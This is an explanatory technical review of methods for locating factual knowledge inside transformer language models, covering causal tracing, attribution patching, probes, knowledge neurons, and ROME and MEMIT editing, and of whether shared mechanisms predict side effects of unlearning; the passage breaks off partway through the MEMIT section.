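# Locating knowledge in language models for unlearning, and whether shared mechanisms predict side effects

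## What do unlearning, localisation and side effects mean here?

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for making a trained model behave as though it had never seen a chosen part of its training data. Interest in applying it to large language models comes partly from privacy law, since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the deletion of their personal data. It also comes from copyright disputes, and some researchers want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. In principle, developers could remove the relevant documents and train again from scratch, but this usually costs too much for a large model, so researchers adjust the existing model instead.

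*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the training data into a forget set, which the update should remove, and a retain set, which is everything else. Ideally, the updated model would behave like one trained on the retain set alone. Nobody can list everything that a large model has learned, so in practice the retain set is a sample of examples that researchers use in training or testing to keep the rest of the model's knowledge intact. A benign fact is any fact outside the forget set that the model should still know after the update, whether or not it appears in that sample. A side effect is an unwanted change that the update causes in the model's abilities or its knowledge of benign facts. Some papers call this collateral damage or collateral forgetting.

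Localisation means choosing the components or weights thought to be responsible for a piece of knowledge. Localised unlearning changes only those, in the hope of removing the knowledge more thoroughly and with fewer side effects.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns each token a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position and leaves the earlier content in place:

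new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

The two added terms come from attention heads and MLP layers. For each position, an attention head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the current position's vector. Only attention heads move information between positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

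The billions of numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them by gradient descent. A loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased. The training program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Most unlearning methods use the same procedure with a different loss.

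### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to interpret them that much of the work on localisation has adopted. Take each row of the first matrix as a key kᵢ and the matching row of the second as a value vᵢ. The incoming vector x has some degree of match with each key, and that match gives a coefficient, mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ), where f is the non-linear function. Leaving aside a constant term, the layer's output is then

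output = Σ mᵢ vᵢ

that is, the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. A key that matches strongly brings in a large amount of its value, and a key that does not match brings in little or nothing.

To find out what the keys respond to, the team sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 such memories per layer, and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The patterns were mostly superficial in the lower layers, such as a shared last word, and more often topics in the upper layers, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, the token to which a value vector gave the highest probability matched the next word of the passage that most activated its key in only about 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

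The more important result for unlearning is that a layer's output combines many memories. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single memory in it. A fact therefore need not have its own row that someone could delete. The same value vectors contribute to many outputs, which is the first reason to expect side effects. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) also distinguishes factual recall from feature combination, in which the layer merges properties already present in its input, and describes both as happening within a single MLP.

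### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a competent model puts most of its probability on "basketball". *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, analyses how a model does this. It uses Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the sport, so the model has to combine the two before it can recall anything about the person.

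A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for a given behaviour. The one they found has three steps. First, attention heads in the first two layers (0 and 1) combine the name tokens at the last token of the name. MLP layers 2 to 6 then add the athlete's attributes to the vector at that position, which is called fact lookup. Much later, in a step called attribute extraction, a few attention heads, most importantly one in layer 16, carry the sport from the name to the last token of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer.

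Several experiments support the division. The team replaced everything the model does from layer 16 onwards with a simple linear readout built from the weights of the layer-16 head, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Applied to earlier layers, the same readout recovered the sport for about 90% of athletes by layer 6. It also worked fairly well when the model had seen only the athlete's name, so the model does not need a question about sport to start the lookup. The starting accuracy was 100% because the team kept only athletes for whom the model already gave the right sport more than half its probability, a filter they acknowledge lets in some lucky guesses.

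Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of facts in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They ran about 1,200 prompts on each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. They converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of words and counted how many of the top 50 occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the later layers, the share was close to half. Cancelling the output of the early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. They also found evidence of extraction. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output at the prompt's last token had the final answer as its top word in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Before extraction, the answer ranked around thousandth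 on average in the subject's vector, so extraction involves selecting it from among many higher-ranked words.

However, the same study found that in 30.2% of the GPT-2 cases where attention extracted the answer, the weights of at least one attention head already linked the subject to the attribute. Some factual knowledge is therefore stored in the heads that extract answers, and an update confined to the lookup layers would not change it.

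*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the staged account canonical, and *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites, early layers at the subject and later layers at the last token, in every text-only model it tested. Other work has complicated the account without overturning it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), describe recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the correct answer. Architecture may matter too. Choe, Cho and colleagues, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), found the usual early-MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen-family models the early attention layers contributed more. That result needs some caution because it rests on 100 facts per model, the models shown in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and one of the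 three tests did not show the attention effect.

Redundancy is the complication most relevant to unlearning, because disabling one route to a fact may not remove it if the model can use another. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. The experiment let chosen layers process the true subject, gave the remaining layers activations from a different subject, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. Across 2,000 facts in each of two 8-billion-weight models, recall usually needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For about four facts in five, the search also found a second set of layers that was enough for recall, generally a longer and deeper one. The paper leaves open whether models use these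 alternatives in ordinary operation or only under the intervention.

### Editing, removal and suppression

Editing replaces a model's answer, while unlearning removes it. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) do both with the athletes in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. In one editing task, they train the model to answer "golf" for every athlete who plays a particular sport, such as basketball. In the unlearning task, they try to remove the correct association without specifying a replacement. A tester can check an edit by seeing whether the model gives the new answer. Success is less clear for unlearning, because a model can stop saying "basketball" for many reasons.

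After unlearning, a model may fail to produce some knowledge because the knowledge has gone, or because it remains in the weights and something later in the computation blocks it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts methods by which of two goals they are intended to achieve: removal, which tries to eliminate the knowledge itself, or suppression, which controls only what the model outputs and accepts that it may still encode the knowledge. Suppression may be enough to filter hazardous answers, but a legal duty to erase someone's data may require removal. The survey warns that many methods intended to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it.

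A prompt in the original wording cannot show whether the update erased the facts or only hid them. Guo and his co-authors therefore also ask for the sport in multiple-choice form, try to read it from the model's internal vectors, and run a relearning test, which briefly retrains the model after unlearning to see whether supposedly removed knowledge returns. In their version, they retrain on half of the altered facts and test on the other half. If the untrained half also returns, the update probably hid the facts rather than erasing them.

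### The update objectives

The experiments repeatedly use a few objectives. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set at each step, making the original answers less probable. Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set as a second term, to preserve performance on that set.

Gradient ascent has no natural end. Zhang and colleagues point out that its push on an example does not fade once the model has stopped giving that answer, so the weights keep drifting until the output turns to gibberish. Their own objective, negative preference optimisation or NPO, adds a brake. With p for the current probability of the original answer and p₀ for its probability before unlearning, NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

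(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive number that the experimenter sets. The push on each example shrinks as p falls. With β = 1, an answer that has dropped to a tenth of its original probability receives about 18% of the push it received at the start. As β approaches zero the brake disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. SimNPO is a later simplification that drops the comparison with p₀ and adjusts for the length of the answer.

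RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) targets the model's internal vectors instead of its answer probabilities. It trains the model so that text from the forget set produces vectors close to a random direction, which later layers cannot use. The *SoK* survey classifies RMU as a suppression method, and gradient ascent and NPO as methods that aim at removal.

### Why one score at one stopping point misleads

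All these updates run for many steps, and the experimenter chooses when to stop. On TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, Zhang and colleagues tracked gradient ascent over a full run. General performance soon fell to zero. The forgetting score, which compares the model with one that never saw the forgotten authors, improved briefly and then dropped as well. A researcher using the same method and data could therefore report a success or a ruined model, depending on whether they stopped during that brief improvement or a little later.

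Unlearning methods are hard to compare using a single measurement of forgetting and retention. Suppose method A erases 90% of the forget set and leaves 80% of benign facts intact, while method B erases 70% and leaves 95%. Neither is plainly better, and the difference may only reflect that A ran for longer. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to earlier work on localised unlearning, which often reported a single point, and compares methods in two other ways. The first runs each method until general performance has fallen to 95% of its starting value, then compares how much each has forgotten. The second plots retention against forgetting throughout the run and measures the area under the curve. A method is better if it retains more at every level of forgetting. The area alone can hide cases where one method retains more than another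 at mild forgetting but less at severe forgetting, so the first comparison is a useful check.

Even a full curve usually measures retention as an average. Guo and colleagues, for instance, check for side effects partly with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. An update could leave that score unchanged and still erase what the model knows about a few dozen baseball players. Detecting that loss requires tests on individual benign facts, and preventing it would be easier if someone could predict which facts were at risk.

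### Two separate questions

Updating only the components that store or retrieve a fact may give researchers a better trade-off curve, or a removal that survives the relearning test. One reason for doubt is that the model may be able to retrieve the same fact through other components.

The other question is whether mechanism overlap, the degree to which two facts depend on the same components, directions or weights, predicts side effects. The claim is that an update does more damage to a benign fact the more that fact's mechanism overlaps with those of the forgotten facts. Answering yes to one question would not settle the other. Overlap might predict which facts are at risk even if localisation does not improve removal, or localisation might improve removal while overlap fails to predict the remaining damage.

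The athlete example also shows that overlap needs a finer measure than a list of shared components. In Pythia, one head in layer 16 does most of the extraction for basketball, baseball and football players alike, and all of them depend on MLP layers 2 to 6. Every athlete shares almost all of these components with every other, so counting them could not predict which other athletes the model would know less about after an update aimed at Michael Jordan.

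## How do researchers find the parts of a model behind a fact?

Most localisation methods change something inside a model while it answers a question and measure how much the answer changes. Others train a separate classifier to read the model's internal vectors, or use gradients to score individual neurons and weights. Because these methods measure different things, they can identify different parts of the model for the same fact.

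### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The method runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct answer is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter records the vector at every token and layer.
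2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise is about three times as large as the normal variation in such vectors, so the model loses track of the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but at one chosen token and layer the experimenter puts back the vector from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

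If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carried information the model needed. The vector's indirect effect is the increase in that probability from the corrupted run to the restored run, and the total effect is the difference in probability between the clean and corrupted runs.

Meng and colleagues averaged these quantities over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. For the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15, the averages work out as follows:

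| Run | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Clean | 27.0% |
| Corrupted | 8.4% |
| Restored | 17.1% |

The indirect effect is 17.1 − 8.4 = 8.7 percentage points, and the total effect is 27.0 − 8.4 = 18.6 points. Restoring one vector out of several hundred therefore brought back about 47% (8.7/18.6) of the lost probability. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports its results as this percentage, where 0% means no recovery and 100% means full recovery.

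In GPT-2 XL, the effects were large in the last few layers at the prompt's final token, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there, and in the middle layers at the subject's last token. However, the vector at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers have added, so a high score there does not mean layer 15 itself supplied the fact. Restoring only the MLP outputs at the subject's last token gave an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention.

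A further experiment tested whether the effect of restoring a vector depended on the MLP layers. The team restored a clean vector at an early layer but held the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. The restored vector then lost its effect, so an early vector helps only if later MLP layers can process it. Vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect under the same treatment. Holding attention outputs to their corrupted values instead did not produce a similar pattern.

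These results are about activations, the temporary values that a model computes for one prompt. Meng and colleagues treat storage in the weights as a further hypothesis, which they test by editing a single MLP layer. They also conjecture that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If that is right, an update might also work at layers other than the one where the effect peaks.

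### Attribution patching

Causal tracing needs a separate run for every vector. A twelve-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 576 of them, so a full map for one fact takes 576 restored runs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the effects at once using a gradient. For a component with activation a,

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a

Here M measures the model's answer. It may be the probability of the correct answer, or the difference between the logits of a correct and an incorrect answer. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The gradient ∂M/∂a, taken in the corrupted run, is the rate at which M changes with each number in the activation. Scoring every component takes only one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass to compute gradients.

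Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 1) in the clean run and (1, 2) in the corrupted run. If the gradient of the answer's probability is (0.04, 0.01), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.04 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.07. Restoring the clean values should raise the probability by about seven percentage points.

The formula assumes that the model's answer changes linearly between the two activations. This approximation can fail badly when the corrupted run lies on a flat part of the curve, where changing the activation slightly has no effect but replacing it completely would restore the answer. Guo and colleagues consider the approximation acceptable and use it as one of their localisation methods.

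### Edge attribution patching and circuits

Edge attribution patching, introduced by Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy in 2023, applies the same approximation to connections. Each component's input is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, because they all add to the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore ask what would happen if component v received the clean output of component u while everything else it received stayed corrupted. The estimated effect of that connection is

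(u_clean − u_corrupted) · ∂M/∂(input to v)

Researchers keep the connections with the largest effects, positive or negative, as a candidate circuit. An earlier method, automated circuit discovery (ACDC), is slower because it actually patches activations over and over.

Examining the connections between components can distinguish facts that rely on the same components. For example, a model might use the same attention head to recall two athletes' sports, but that head might depend more on the output of an MLP in layer 3 for one athlete and on the output of an MLP in layer 5 for the other.

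### Path patching

Path patching also works on connections, but it measures the effect by running the model. The experimenter changes what one component (the sender) passes to another (the receiver) and leaves the sender's other connections unchanged. The change in the final logits shows how much that path matters.

Guo and colleagues used path patching to find fact lookup in CounterFact. They first patched the direct paths from each attention head and MLP to the output, and interpreted components with a large direct effect as extracting the answer. They then patched the paths from MLPs to those extraction components, and selected the MLPs that changed the difference between the correct and incorrect logits by more than 0.02. These MLPs affect the answer by supplying something that the extraction components use.

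The second step depends on the first being right. If the experimenter leaves a component out of the extraction group, any MLP that works mainly through it will score too low. The cutoff of 0.02 is also a choice, and a lower one would have produced a larger set of lookup layers.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict a property, without changing the model. Guo and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the vectors at each layer to predict each athlete's sport. Accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so the researchers took the MLPs in those layers as the site of fact lookup.

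A rise in probe accuracy shows that the sport has become easier to read from the vectors, but it doesn't show which component caused the change. Guo and colleagues found that attention heads after layer 2 also affected this information. They localised to MLPs and left the heads out, partly because the heads might have other roles, such as combining the parts of a name, and partly because earlier work had given the main role to MLPs.

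A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. A classifier might pick up a clue in the athlete's name that plays no part in the model's answer. Probing is also impractical for some datasets. The athletes fall into three groups with hundreds of examples in each, but CounterFact has too many different answers for this kind of classifier, so the same team used path patching there.

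### Knowledge neurons

The methods so far usually select whole layers or attention heads, which are much larger than a single neuron in an MLP layer. A neuron corresponds to one coefficient mᵢ in the key-value description, together with the value vector it multiplies. In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues proposed that each fact corresponds to a small set of neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They could increase the probability of "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is" by amplifying the neurons they had identified.

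They found the neurons using integrated gradients. An ordinary gradient measures the result of a tiny change, and it may be close to zero for an important neuron if the model is already almost certain of its answer. Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from zero. The experimenter scales all of a layer's activations up from nothing to their normal values and adds up the gradients along the way. If h is the list of activations in a layer and P(αh) is the probability of the correct token when the experimenter multiplies them all by α, the score of neuron i is

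hᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αh)/∂hᵢ dα

Programs approximate the integral with an average over a fixed number of steps, often 20. The scores in a layer add up to the answer's probability with the layer's neurons intact minus its probability with all of them set to zero, so each score is that neuron's share of the layer's effect.

### The scores in WAGLE and MemFlex

WAGLE and MemFlex, two methods designed for unlearning, account for an update's effect on the retain set as well as the forget set. WAGLE scores individual weights. The first term of the score multiplies the weight's value by the gradient of the forget-set loss to estimate how much that loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A second term uses the gradient on the retain set to adjust the score for the likely effect on knowledge the model should keep.

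MemFlex scores LoRA modules, which are pairs of small matrices that researchers train alongside a model's existing weights to change its behaviour with little compute. It compares the gradients that the forget and retain sets produce in each module. A module is a good target if the forget-set gradient is large and points in a sufficiently different direction from the retain-set gradient. Its score doesn't purely measure where a fact is, since a weight can be important to the fact and still be a poor target because benign facts also depend on it.

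Lee and colleagues compared WAGLE and MemFlex with random selection on the invented authors in TOFU. They adapted each method's scores to rank value vectors, applied NPO to the top 10% and measured the area under the curve of retention against forgetting. On Llama-3.1-8B, WAGLE scored 0.525, MemFlex 0.491 and random selection 0.529. On OLMo2-7B, WAGLE scored 0.517, MemFlex 0.508 and random selection 0.582. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that converting weight and module scores into value-vector scores may not reflect how the methods were meant to work. The results could also mean either that the methods chose the wrong place or that they chose the right place but the choice made little difference to unlearning. Researchers can study this question by deciding in advance where a model will store something.

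### Why output tracing tends to favour extraction

Guo and colleagues call methods output tracing if they score a component only by its effect on the model's final answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching are both output tracing. Guo and colleagues instead identify an intermediate state, such as the athlete's vector once it encodes the athlete's sport, and look for the components that produce it. A probe tests for the intermediate state directly, and the two-step path patching described above is used to find what feeds the extraction components.

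Output tracing is likely to favour attribute extraction over lookup. The components that extract an answer act directly on the output, and the same few often serve many facts, so their effects are large and easy to detect. Lookup is spread over several MLP layers, so restoring one layer may do little while the others are still corrupted, even if together they supply the whole fact. A researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring components could therefore find the extraction heads but miss much of the lookup.

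The evidence for this is much better for attribution patching than for causal tracing. Guo and colleagues examined what each method selected for a set of 16 CounterFact facts, after fixing the total number of selected weights:

| Localiser | Share of extraction heads selected | Share of extraction MLPs selected | Share of lookup MLPs selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 50% | 60% | 9% |
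| Causal tracing | 30% | 30% | 36% |

Attribution patching strongly favoured extraction, but causal tracing selected a slightly larger share of the lookup MLPs than of the extraction components. On the athletes, causal tracing favoured later MLPs in Gemma-7B but gave high scores to some of the early lookup layers in Gemma-2-9B. The original causal tracing results on GPT-2 XL also had a strong peak at the subject's tokens, well before extraction. Not every output-tracing method misses lookup, then, although Guo and colleagues find that the choice of method has large consequences for unlearning.

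### Testing localisers on planted memories

Nobody knows exactly which neurons store a fact that a model learned in ordinary training. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) avoided this problem by making models memorise new sentences using neurons they had chosen. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence, they randomly chose a small percentage of neurons across all layers and trained only those neurons' value vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then ran each localiser and counted how many of the chosen neurons it found.

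Researchers tested five methods for finding the neurons a model uses to reproduce a sentence. One was integrated gradients, the method used to identify knowledge neurons. The simplest multiplied the size of each neuron's activation by the length of its value vector. Another switched off every neuron, one at a time, and recorded the increase in loss. The last two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, came from research on making networks smaller. Both learn a mask over all the neurons that keeps as few as possible active while the model can still reproduce the sentence, and Hard Concrete also pushes the mask values close to 0 or 1.

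A second experiment used text that the models had memorised during their original training. For each of 500 sequences, the team gave Pythia-6.9B the first 32 tokens and checked how many of the next 48 it predicted correctly. They then switched off the 0.5% of neurons that a localiser had ranked highest in each layer except the bottom one, and measured how much accuracy fell on that sequence and on the other memorised sequences. The table gives results for Pythia-6.9B. The recall column is for memories planted in 1% of the value vectors, with each localiser allowed to select 1% of neurons.

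| Localiser | Planted neurons recovered | Accuracy lost on the target sequence | Accuracy lost on other sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 36.8% | 57.7% | 14.7% |
| Slimming | 39.9% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8% | 32.3% | 4.9% |
| Activation size | 7.9% | 26.8% | 8.1% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Chang and colleagues call all five methods promising, and all did far better than chance, but their precision was poor. In this test, each method selected as many neurons as the team had trained, so its recall is also the share of the neurons it selected that were correct. Integrated gradients recovered nearly 13 times as many planted neurons as random selection, but about seven in eight of the neurons it selected were wrong. Recovery improved when the memory occupied only 0.1% of the value vectors. In that case, with the top 0.5% selected, Hard Concrete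 recovered 82.3% of the planted neurons and integrated gradients recovered 39.6%.

The exhaustive method, which switches off one neuron at a time, was not the best in either experiment on the smaller models where the team could run it. Its results did not reliably predict the effect of switching off many neurons together. Redundancy among neurons would explain this. The method also took about eight and a half hours for a single sequence in Pythia-6.9B, compared with one minute for Hard Concrete.

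The last column of the table is the most relevant to side effects. The neurons selected for one sequence were not specific to it, and the methods that damaged the target most also did the most damage elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete had selected for one postal address caused large losses on other addresses, and similar interference occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The interference was concentrated in related material, and accuracy on other sequences fell by only 4.8% on average, compared with 57.1% on the target, so these results do not show that all memories used the same neurons.

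Chang and colleagues give two possible explanations for the confusion. The localiser may fail to separate neurons that are distinct, which would call for better methods. Or the model may use the same neurons for related sequences, in which case no localiser could separate them completely, and this would limit how cleanly anyone could remove one sequence.

Planted memories have limitations as a test. Some of the trained neurons may contribute nothing to the memory, which would make recall look worse than it is. Ordinary training updates the whole model rather than a random set of value vectors, so it could leave a different pattern. The experiments also ignore attention, and they use whole passages of text rather than facts, which a model should be able to state however someone words the question.

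### When the selected neurons change with the wording

If a fact sits in a fixed set of neurons, a localiser should find roughly the same set for "The capital of Ireland is" and "Ireland's capital city is". Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on three models using ParaRel, a dataset of facts with several phrasings each. They found the knowledge neurons for every phrasing and calculated a consistency score:

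consistency = neurons selected for more than one phrasing / neurons selected for any phrasing

Suppose three phrasings give the neuron sets {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {F, G, H}. Only one of the eight neurons, A, appears in more than one set, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125. The measure is lenient because a neuron counts as shared even if it is missing from most of the sets.

The team called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a chosen threshold. In Llama-3-8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent according to all three localisers, compared with 55% in Llama-2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the raw scores were low throughout. Even the facts classed as consistent in Llama-3-8B averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, so more than 80% of their neurons typically appeared for only one phrasing.

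The differences affected how well the team could erase facts. They found the neurons for one phrasing and set the corresponding MLP weights to zero. On a scale where 1 is complete success, erasure of inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B scored 0.34 for that phrasing but 0.04 for the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing at once raised the score on the other phrasings to 0.40 for inconsistent facts, but it also damaged the model's other abilities. The score for preserving unrelated answers fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled.

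Chen and colleagues conclude that for many facts the neurons depend on the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones become active. They show that suppressing or amplifying the neurons found for one phrasing of a query considerably changes the probability of the answer to that phrasing, but for inconsistent facts, neurons found for other phrasings have much less effect.

Another possible reading is that the fact has a stable location but the localiser does not find it reliably. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) reports that models answer some phrasings much better than others, and cautions that finding neurons from a single prompt may give inaccurate results. The planted-memory experiments make this reading a serious possibility. If most of the neurons that integrated gradients select are wrong, and the mistakes vary from prompt to prompt, the sets will overlap very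 little even for a fact with a fixed location. The erasure results are harder to explain as noise, because the selected neurons mattered for the phrasing used to find them. But they may have mattered for extracting the answer in that wording rather than for storing the fact.

The structure of a transformer gives some reason to suspect this. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so when a prompt begins with the subject, rewording the rest cannot change the activations at the subject's tokens, including what lookup adds there. Rewording can still change the activations at later tokens, where extraction takes place, and the gradient that determines a neuron's score. The model could therefore look up a fact in the same place every time, and the scoring could still identify different knowledge neurons for each phrasing.

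### Judging one localiser by another

When the storage site of a fact is unknown, agreement with another localiser is not a reliable check on a localiser. In comparing output tracing with lookup, Guo and colleagues measured how much of the lookup mechanism each method had selected, but they had defined that mechanism through their own path patching. Their localisation therefore contains 100% of it by construction, and they say that the comparison does not evaluate their own method. If path patching had missed some of the layers that hold the facts, a rival method that found those layers would have received no credit for it.

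Agreement between methods is also weak evidence when they share a flaw. The three localisers in the consistency study all build on integrated gradients, so a problem with that technique could affect all of them in the same way. The second experiment by Chang and colleagues may also favour Slimming and Hard Concrete, because it scores methods by turning neurons off and these two learn which neurons to turn off. The experiment with planted memories is a more independent check, and the same two methods came out ahead there too.

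Changing a fact by editing the weights at a supposed location does not prove that the fact is stored there, because training can often adjust the wrong weights to produce the desired answer. Meng and colleagues offer successful edits as evidence for storage in the middle MLP layers, but Peter Hase and colleagues argued in 2023 that editing success is unrelated to causal tracing results. Chang and colleagues only switched neurons off because that leaves much less freedom to compensate for a bad choice of location.

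## How is a fact edited or removed once it has been located?

Once a localiser has identified some components, a researcher can calculate new weights for them with a formula, train only those weights, or delete vectors from them. These approaches rest on different assumptions about how weights store a fact, and they protect benign facts in different ways.

### ROME

Rank-one model editing (ROME) was introduced in the same paper as causal tracing. Meng and colleagues edit W, the second matrix of a single MLP layer, and treat the whole matrix as a memory. Here a key k is the full list of coefficients m₁, m₂, … that a prompt produces in the layer, rather than one row of the first matrix, and its value is the layer's output, Wk.

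To change the model's answer about where the Space Needle is, the researcher first needs the subject's key, k₁. ROME records the coefficients at the subject's last token in about 50 short random texts that end with "Space Needle", and averages them. The researcher then uses gradient descent to find a new value, v₁. This search keeps the weights fixed and changes only the layer's output vector at that token until the model answers "Paris" instead of "Seattle". A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still describes it as the same kind of thing.

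The edit is a matrix Δ that the researcher adds to W. The new matrix must return v₁ for k₁, so with r = v₁ − Wk₁ for the gap between the wanted and the current value,

Δk₁ = r

Many matrices satisfy this, and ROME chooses the one that least changes the values of other keys. If the columns of K are the keys of everything else the layer stores, ROME aims to minimise ‖ΔK‖², the sum of the squared changes in their values. Meng and colleagues describe this as fitting the old associations as closely as possible, which is equivalent because they assume that W already fits those associations as well as any matrix could.

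The standard method for a minimum under a constraint (Lagrange multipliers) gives ΔC = Λk₁ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ is the covariance of the keys, without subtracting their mean, and Λ is an unknown vector. Therefore Δ = Λk₁ᵀC⁻¹, and substituting this into Δk₁ = r gives Λ. The result is

Δ = r k₁ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

This is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

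A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Suppose the keys have four times as much squared length along the first coordinate as along the second, so that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and let k₁ = (1, 1). The formula gives Δ = r × (0.2, 0.8), which shifts the value of a benign key at (1, 0) by 0.2r and that of one at (0, 1) by 0.8r. Without C, both would shift by 0.5r. Including C reduces the total squared change over all keys from 1.25‖r‖² to 0.8‖r‖² by moving the disturbance from a direction that many keys use to one that few use. ROME therefore keeps the total change small without guaranteeing that any particular fact is preserved. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows that another key's value stays exactly the same only if that key is orthogonal to k₁ after rescaling by C.

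CounterFact tests for this kind of damage with neighbourhood prompts, which are about other subjects that share the edited subject's true answer. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, a prompt might be about the location of the Louvre. The score is the share of these prompts on which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one. In GPT-2 XL, the score was 78.1% before editing and 75.4% after a ROME edit, while ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced it to 40.4%. The ROME edits also held for 96.4% of paraphrases.

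The zsRE question-answering dataset tests one unrelated fact for each edit. Accuracy on these facts was 24.2% both before and after ROME, and 23.2% after fine-tuning. Testing random facts could therefore hardly distinguish a method that ruined most neighbouring facts from one that left nearly all of them intact. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that zsRE's specificity score is not sensitive to model damage, and designed CounterFact partly for that reason.

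### MEMIT

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, the two have the same objective, except that ROME requires the new value exactly and MEMIT only asks for a close fit. With the new keys and values as the columns of K₁ and V₁, MEMIT minimises

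‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖²

where K₀ holds the keys to preserve. The solution is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

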